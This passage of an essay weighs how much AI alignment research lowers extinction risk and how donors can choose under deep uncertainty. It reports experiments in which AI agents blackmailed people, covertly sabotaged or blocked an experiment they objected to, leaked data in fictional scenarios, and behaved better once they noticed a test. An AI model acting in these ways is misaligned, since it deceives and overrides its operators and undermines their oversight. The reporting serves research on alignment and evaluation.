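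Not every method works this well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well. The model gave better answers to questions that resembled the documents, but it behaved no better as an agent. Documents about badly behaved AIs improved its conversations about as much as documents about well-behaved ones. Anthropic used different documents, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody fully understands yet.

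Fixing one failure also does not remove the others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures after developers had worked on the blackmail problem. In one scenario, an AI agent had to run an experiment that it objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted secretly once, and the remaining ten never did, though many of them changed or blocked the experiment without permission and told the team. Because the researchers deliberately looked for scenarios that produce failures, these rates do not show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

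### From a test score to extinction risk

No experiment measures extinction risk, so researchers have to use the rate of bad behaviour in tests as a proxy. Estimating how much a lower rate reduces extinction risk takes at least two guesses: how much of the improvement will carry over to more capable systems in real situations, and how much of the total risk comes from the kind of failure tested.

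Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in the experiment, a reduction of 71%. The other figures in this estimate are assumptions. If a fifth of the reduction carries over outside the experiment, a tenth of the risk comes from such failures, and the total risk is 10%, the method averts about 1,400 microdooms. If the first two assumptions are each five times too high, it averts 57.

The risk can also rise while behaviour improves. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin". In the same report, Anthropic judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. For example, if bad actions become half as common but each does four times as much harm, the expected harm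 doubles.

Models that recognise tests weaken the proxy further. For example, a model might behave perfectly whenever it notices a test and misbehave half the time otherwise. If it notices 20% of tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 40%. If further training raises the share of tests it notices to 90%, the measured rate will fall to 5%, even though the model behaves just as badly outside tests as before.

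Something like this may already have happened. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model that rarely misbehaved in tests did so more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to noticing a test. Anthropic said it withheld full results of the blackmail tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, had often said that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those are the only two released models that Anthropic had trained on close copies of the test scenarios. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason. Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier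 models.

Models do not always behave better when they notice a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs that Lynch and colleagues analysed. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. The title of the *Sycophancy* paper suggests that some models may misbehave because they think researchers want them to. Test results could therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

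More realistic tests would help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI. Being given such a task is therefore good evidence to a model that it is being tested, however realistic the details are. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some models react to signs of a test by accident and others because it serves their aims, and that both behave the same way in the test. Evidence from inside the model can help when behaviour alone is ambiguous. For example, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5 registered some of its destructive actions as wrong while carrying them out.

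### Safety scores that rise with capability

Scores on some safety tests would improve even if nobody did safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of standard knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
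|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social bias | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm and seeks less power in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees less with whatever the user thinks | −67% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%, so the first three tests in the table measured little besides capability. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

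Because of this correlation, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research caused the rise. The research may still have helped, since companies with the best models may also do the most safety research, which would produce the same correlation. The negative correlations are more encouraging for a donor, because they show which problems will not be solved just by making models larger.

Studies of newer models give a more mixed picture. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for AI agents. One test, R-Judge, asks models whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' scores on it correlated with their general knowledge at 0.71 when spotting unsafe and harmless records counted equally, but at 0.16 when only spotting harmless ones counted. Under the official scoring, a program that always answered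 "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. More knowledgeable models were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios.

Small samples also gave misleading results. Wang and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off between two kinds of safety when they tested seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18. Other recent tests had mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable agents generally operated computers more safely. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

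OpenAI's comparison of two versions of the same model is a better way to isolate the effect of research. Both versions used the same amount of computing, so extra computing cannot explain the 9.1-point gain. But it is hard to say what the gain measures, because the average correlation between one alignment test and another was only about 0.1 across OpenAI's models. A model that does well on one test may do badly on another.

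### More useful products, sooner

Safety research could also raise the risk. The oldest dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into assistants that millions of people wanted to use. Critics argue that this brought money into AI and sped up the whole field. The 79% correlation for MT-Bench fits their view that satisfying people's preferences depends largely on capability, since people prefer smarter answers.

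Christiano, who helped develop the method, has replied that companies would soon have found it or something similar, and that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems. Safety methods that make products better also have a practical advantage. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so a method that reduces usefulness only slightly can achieve more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning, which perform better and are easier to oversee.

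Even a small speed-up could matter, though. If each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, then bringing dangerous AI forward by one day adds about 27 microdooms of risk. A researcher whose career averts seven microdooms would cancel that benefit by bringing dangerous AI forward about six hours. Both numbers are guesses, but they are a reason to include alignment research's side effects on AI capabilities in the estimate.

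### Safer systems, bolder developers

People sometimes respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In *notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

In Trammell's model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a developer then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. Humanity survives with probability exp(−C/S). If it does, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. As C increases, the benefit rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer's expected benefit is highest where these rates are equal, at C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Once S exceeds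 k, more safety work therefore leads the developer to deploy a more capable system, and if k is positive, the chance of survival falls.

The table uses k = 1. It also shows what happens if the developer cannot gain from going beyond a capability of 3, and if it goes to 3 regardless of the danger.

| Safety work (S) | Survival: cautious developer, no limit on C | Survival: cautious developer, C at most 3 | Survival: developer always chooses C = 3 |
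|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% | 74% |
| 40 | 38% | 93% | 93% |

Safety work always helps if the developer is reckless. It does harm if the developer is cautious and has much more to gain from going further. If C is limited, it does harm at first but helps later.

Competition can produce a similar result. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Robert Trager and three co-authors modelled competing companies that trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *announcing the spt model web app for ai governance* explains that a breakthrough that makes every system safer also lets each company take more risk to improve performance, which can cancel the whole benefit. This does not happen if companies are already pushing performance as far as is practical. In the model, total risk ends up higher than before only under restrictive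 assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Research that lowered the risk could therefore start a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports somewhat similar behaviour in people. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development.

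A reader of Trammell's essay replied that developers are not holding back much for safety, so they have little caution to give up. If so, the last column of the table applies. Trammell mostly agreed about the present but thought restraint could grow as AI becomes more dangerous and more valuable. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model for security and alignment reasons suggests that some restraint now exists, and better alignment methods would have given the company less reason to wait.

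The same reader also argued that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the danger is. Without that agreement, the most optimistic developer is likely to press ahead while the others wait. Trammell's model leaves out this benefit because it has only one developer. Trammell also suggests combining safety research with rules that cap capability, which would stop developers from responding to safety gains by building more capable systems.

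### Fewer warnings

Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to alert people before a catastrophe. Research could remove those warnings if it corrects the visible failures of today's models but leaves their cause in place. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers who train a model on copies of a test may lose the ability to detect a problem that is still there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until a particular context brings it out.

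But safety researchers also create warnings. The blackmail experiment hurt nobody, and its result led Anthropic to change how it trains its models. A real accident might persuade more people, but it would have victims, and governments might still not act. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic tried in its later work on blackmail.

### Work that would have happened anyway

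Companies have commercial reasons to fix many failures, since few customers want an agent that might blackmail them. An outside researcher working on one of these failures may bring the solution forward by only a few months. Outside work can also lead a company to do less of its own, which Trammell calls crowding out. This is separate from the chance that another applicant would have filled the researcher's job, which some estimates of a career's value already include.

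Other research is worth far more to the world than to any company that might pay for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies underfund safety research because it has high fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save each of five companies $4 million in expected losses. It would save them $20 million in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. The difference between public and private benefit is larger for extinction, because most of the loss would fall on people who are neither owners nor customers of these companies. Donors can therefore expect to add the most by funding research that would help every developer but that no developer would profit from funding alone.

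### The net effect

One calculation can combine all of these corrections. Suppose a project would avert 10 microdooms before any corrections. If 60% of that benefit would have happened anyway, the project itself averts only 4. If it also raises the risk by 3 microdooms because developers move faster, the net effect is 1 microdoom averted. The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates of real projects.

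| Illustrative project | Gross effect (microdooms averted) | Would have happened anyway | Added by the project | Side effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves a product | 10 | 60% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Same, larger side effect | 10 | 60% | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Same, more of it would have happened anyway | 10 | 80% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| No company has a reason to fund it | 5 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

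The side effect in this calculation should include only the harm that the project itself adds. If the research causes 3 microdooms of harm in total, but 60% of that would have happened anyway, the project adds only 1.2. The net effect is then 2.8 microdooms instead of 1.

A project that reduces risk on average can also have a large chance of doing harm. Suppose the side effect of the product-improving project is equally likely to add 0 or 6 microdooms. The project still averts 1 microdoom in expectation, but its true effect is either to avert 4 or to add 2. A donor who could find out which before paying would fund the project only if it reduced risk, and would avert 2 microdooms on average instead of 1.

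## Choosing under deep uncertainty

Changing a single guess can flip an estimate from a project averting a microdoom to the project adding one. Planners call uncertainty "deep" when people cannot agree on, or justify, which model or probabilities to use. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. Decision theorists have instead proposed several rules for choosing in such cases, though different rules can lead a donor to different choices from the same numbers.

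### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by relying on personal judgement backed by a good record. They argue that none of these works for AI-caused extinction.

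Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers", because forecasters have only judgement to base them on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, and its estimate might change by about 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. But Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

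A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show which is better under the Brier score. It takes so many because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem than the number of forecasts. Organisers could find 800 rare events, but they could not show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to superhuman AI.

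Narayanan and Kapoor aim their critique at governments. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs, so officials need probabilities they can explain to the public. They do not object to private decision makers, such as companies and presumably donors, using forecasts. Shendruk (2026) goes further in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. When Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Shendruk called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign".

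One reply is that people can learn about an event before it happens. A commenter on *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* points out that someone who knew enough physics and geology could work out what a giant impact does to a planet without having seen one. The commenter thinks ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and geopolitics is relevant to AI in the same way. It is, but people who have all this knowledge still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

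Deciding to do nothing also assumes a probability. Suppose a programme would cost the US government $10 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the programme is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.03%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, or as if the programme would achieve less. Chappell (2024) argues in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* that people who refuse to put a number on something often end up counting it as zero.

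Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if, as they argue, nobody can estimate the risk. Their argument is a good reason not to treat estimates of the risk as measurements, but it does not make a low estimate the neutral choice.

### How wide the answer is

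The results of Cotton-Barratt's formula depend heavily on the inputs. The table uses a field of 2,500 researchers and two estimates of the total risk: 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in 2022, and 25%, the median at the 2026 Summit. For each estimate, it shows the effect of adding one researcher if doubling the field would remove 1% or 10% of that risk. The numbers of lives are based on a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people.

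| Total risk | Doubling the field removes 1% of the risk | Doubling the field removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.02 microdooms (175 lives) | 0.2 microdooms (1,750 lives) |
| 25% | 1.4 microdooms (11,500 lives) | 14 microdooms (115,000 lives) |

The largest number is more than 600 times the smallest. Some of that gap comes from different definitions rather than disagreement, because the 0.38% covers only extinction caused by AI, while the 25% covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no cause specified. Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of takeovers would result in extinction. If the same fraction applied to the outcomes behind the 25%, only 3.6 of the 14 microdooms would be extinction.

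The range is wide enough to change a donor's decision. Suppose a research career costs $20 million, which would save 5,000 lives at $4,000 each if given to GiveWell's recommended charities. The career would have to avert about 0.63 microdooms to save as many. It averts less than that in both cells of the first row and more in both cells of the second.

### Averaging over models

The standard advice is to give each estimate a weight and act on the average. With equal weights, the next researcher averts 4.0 microdooms, saving about 32,000 lives in expectation, so the donor should fund research. The highest estimate accounts for 90% of that average. But even if the donor gave it a weight of only 10% and split the rest equally among the others, the average would be 1.9 microdooms, which is still enough to favor research.

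Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, defends letting the high estimates dominate. He draws on a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues, who pointed out that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the probability itself. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 5,000 times the model's estimate. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell describes anything from 0.1% to 5% this century as broadly reasonable, leans towards 1%, and admits that these are "basically made-up numbers".

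The donor's decision also depends on which kind of average they use. For the four estimates in the table, the geometric mean is 0.56 microdooms, just below the 0.63 that research needs to beat the charities, while the ordinary mean is above 0.63. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. A commenter thought the essay greatly overstated the case for using a geometric mean. As with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the ordinary mean suits someone who thinks one of the estimates is correct.

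A more basic objection is that nobody can justify the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), discusses a similar problem with missing data, such as the opinions of people who ignore a survey. Researchers can fill the gap with a probability distribution over the missing answers, but they often have little credible basis for choosing one. Dominitz and Manski call the resulting confidence "incredible certitude". They recommend first discarding any option that another option beats or equals in every possible case. They see no single best way to choose among the rest.

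### Sets of probabilities

Someone who can't justify one set of weights can keep several. Theories of imprecise probability represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, and under a common rule, the person should prefer one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the set. The donor's set contains both 0.38% and 25%, and research beats the charities under only one of these, so the rule permits either choice.

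The rule is more helpful for choosing between two research projects. If one project would remove twice as large a share of the risk as another for the same money, it is the better choice whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%. A donor already committed to safety research can therefore often ignore the dispute about the total risk. But the rule excludes fewer options as the set of probabilities grows, and for a very cautious person who rules out no probability, it permits almost every choice.

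*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting uncertainty with two numbers instead of one. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, and one has a star. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. A single probability based only on the sides seen would be 1/3.

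Lohn applies this to the forecasters who gave 0.1% and 25% in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still give these probabilities if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had almost none. They would then disagree only about the reasons for expecting safety. Nobody asked the forecasters the extra question that would show whether this is true, and Lohn suspects that the two groups also differed in Belief.

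The method also involves arbitrary choices. Lohn combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the experts count the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they count it as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. An analyst who has only the experts' original percentages can't tell which case applies.

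### Regret and robustness

Other rules need no weights. Maximin chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret is how much better the best option would have done in the same circumstances. The table applies both rules to the donor's $20 million, using the lowest and highest estimates.

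| How the donor spends $20 million | Lives saved, lowest estimate | Lives saved, highest estimate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on research | 175 | 115,000 | 4,800 |
| Half on each | 2,600 | 60,000 | 55,000 |
| All on charities | 5,000 | 5,000 | 110,000 |

Maximin favours the charities, which save 5,000 lives in either case. Minimax regret favours research, because the donor would save 110,000 fewer lives by wrongly choosing the charities but only 4,800 fewer by wrongly choosing research. If the donor can divide the money in any proportion, giving about 96% to research minimises the maximum regret.

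Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it gives whoever chooses the cases great influence over the result. If the highest estimate were 1.4 microdooms instead of 14, the best split would give research about 58%. If it were 0.2, research would get nothing. Using minimax regret therefore replaces the dispute about how to weight the estimates with one about which estimates are credible enough to include.

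Gan uses minimax regret to study a regulator who must fix an AI company's shares of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. The study compares 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether the danger continues after the period of fast progress, and whether safety work also speeds up capabilities. In the ten where safety work doesn't speed up capabilities, the chosen rule leaves the risk within only 0.28 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved by knowing the truth in advance. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the smallest budget tested, if customers can use the computing power that research later frees.

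A fixed rule can therefore be nearly as good as an informed choice even when both leave a high risk of catastrophe. In Gan's worst case, the risk is 99% under the rule and barely lower under the informed choice. The result also applies only to rules that keep the shares constant, and all 13 possibilities use the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is.

Climate researchers have used the same approach on a larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 combinations of published climate and economic models, derives a policy from each, and checks how the policies perform across possible futures. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts emissions faster. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such work, warns that maximin is often too conservative and that no method gives policymakers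 a unique answer. AI researchers would also have much less to work with, because climate models rest on measured physics, whereas many models of AI risk share the same few guesses. Agreement among a hundred AI risk models might therefore be weak evidence.

Robust planning can also mean choosing an option that does acceptably well in every case. If the donor insists on saving at least 2,500 lives whichever estimate is right, they can spend at most 52% on research. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their advice on restrictions replied that policies should also help if the risk is high, which is a harder test to pass. Better security at AI companies would be useful at almost any level of risk, but it might be far too little if the risk of extinction is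 25%.

### When even the sign is unclear

These calculations all assume that research lowers the risk at least a little. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen have each examined a more radical doubt, known as cluelessness. Every action has effects that continue for centuries, and these may be far larger than the intended ones. If nobody can predict them, it is hard to justify saying that an action does more good than harm.

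Greaves separates two versions of the problem. In the simpler one, we have no more reason to expect good distant effects than bad ones, so the possibilities cancel out. For example, helping a stranger across the road might change the timing of later events, and so who is born, but this could prevent a tyrant's birth as easily as cause it. In the harder version, there are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Alignment research is a harder case because it may prevent a takeover, but it may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, encourage developers to take more risks, or give a dictator more obedient machines.

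Mogensen's argument combines this with sets of probabilities. Suppose a project averts 7 microdooms directly, but its side effects add between 2 and 9. The net effect is then between 5 microdooms averted and 2 added. If the donor's set of probabilities covers that whole range, the project would be worth having under only some of them, even if it were free. Averaging across the set avoids this by producing a single figure, but a small change in the weights could turn that figure from positive to negative.

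Chappell thinks the argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, nobody could expect new paperclip factories to increase the number of paperclips, because the factories might have unforeseen effects that reduce it. He accepts that long-run effects are hard to predict, but thinks this justifies ordinary doubt, not refusing to judge an action at all.

This works well against effects that nobody can name, but less well against known ones. For example, some safety methods also make AI products more useful, and researchers have identified how that could raise the risk but cannot say by how much. A donor can respond by preferring projects with few such side effects. Cluelessness also gives no reason to switch to global health charities, because Mogensen's argument applies to them too. Saving 5,000 lives also changes population and economic growth for centuries. A donor who counts only people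 alive today avoids part of the problem, because effects on them are easier to predict than effects on people a thousand years from now.

### Small chances of vast value

A different worry is that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else. In Pascal's wager, even a small probability that God exists makes belief the best bet, because the reward is infinite. Some people make a similar argument for reducing extinction risk, because the future might contain 10⁵² people.

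Thorstad criticises this reasoning in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He argues that anyone can invent a scenario with vast stakes that would favour the opposite action, such as a dictator who will torture everyone for a very long time. The sensible response, in his view, is to argue that the scenario is implausible rather than invent a benevolent dictator to balance it. He thinks people who give a 1% credence to permanent safety after a few dangerous centuries should likewise argue for that figure. Chappell answers that reasonable people start from different assumptions about what is plausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own low credences as the default.

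Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold. Thorstad lists several proposals: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Émile Borel, and 1 in 2,000 trillion from Bradley Monton. The total risk from AI is far above all of them. Even an estimate of 0.38% is 3,800 times Borel's threshold. One researcher's contribution could be above or below Borel's threshold, which equals one microdoom, because the estimates run from 0.02 to 14 microdooms.

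An individual donation has an even smaller chance of averting catastrophe. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. A $10,000 donation would then have about a 1 in 10 billion chance, far below Borel's threshold. But if 100,000 people each withhold $10,000 for that reason, together they give up the 1 in 100,000 chance, which is above the threshold. This suggests applying the threshold to what a group can achieve, although nobody has a clear rule for who belongs to the group.

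If the vast benefit also requires the future to be extremely safe and a contested moral theory to be true, each with a credence of 1 in 1,000, the donor's chance falls to 1 in 10,000 trillion, which is below even Monton's threshold. The chance for the whole $1 billion is 1 in 100 billion, which is still above that threshold.

None of this affects a donor who counts only present lives, since the numbers of lives in that donor's table are not vast. That donor may still dislike the odds, because even at 14 microdooms a researcher has at least a 99.998% chance of not being the one who averts a catastrophe, while the charities will almost certainly save many people. Whether to prefer the safer option depends on how much risk the donor is willing to accept, which an estimate of extinction risk can't determine.

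### Finding the threshold first

People can avoid much of this difficulty by starting from the decision, as Aryeh Englander of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project advises in an email that Marcus quotes in *p(doom)*. In a comment on the same essay, Englander suggests first finding the probabilities at which the decision would change, then roughly estimating the plausible range. If the whole range falls on one side of the threshold, people don't need a better estimate. Otherwise, they should ask whether more analysis is worth the effort before dividing the problem into smaller questions.

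For the donor choosing between research and GiveWell's charities, the threshold depends on how much doubling the field would achieve:

| Doubling the field removes | Research is better if the total risk is above |
|---|---|
| 10% of the risk | 1.1% |
| 5% of the risk | 2.2% |
| 1% of the risk | 11% |

The disagreement between superforecasters and specialists matters to a donor who accepts the first row, because 0.38% is below the threshold and 25% is above it. The threshold also depends on what else the money could do. If the same $20 million could avert two microdooms through work on pandemics, the total risk in the first row would have to be about 3.5% for AI research to do as much good. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests similar checks, such as whether a project is clearly worse than another the funder could support, or so cost-effective that the exact figure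 doesn't matter.

When the plausible range spans a threshold at which the best choice changes, better information may be worth seeking. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies a standard measure, the expected value of perfect information, to research on global catastrophic risks such as asteroid impacts. This measure is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average result of the best choice made without that knowledge.

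If the donor gives equal weight to the four original estimates, research is the best choice without further information and saves 32,200 lives on average. If the donor could first learn which estimate was right, they would choose the charities if the risk was 0.38% and research if it was 25%, saving 34,200 lives on average. The gain is about 6%, so the donor should pay at most $1.2 million of the $20 million to find out. All of that value comes from learning the total risk. Learning only whether doubling the field removes 1% or 10% of the risk would be worth nothing, because research is better on average in both cases, though only narrowly at 1%.

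Gan finds a similar contrast. Learning in advance whether safety work also speeds up capabilities would cut the regulator's worst regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not change it. In both examples, the useful fact is the one that could change the decision, and even great uncertainty about other facts does no harm.

Real studies provide far less than perfect information. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters, participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they could find to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 5%. A donor should therefore pay much less than $1.2 million for a study like that. Research into whether a safety method speeds up capabilities may be a better use of the money, because experiments can measure that and the results could change which projects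 deserve funding.
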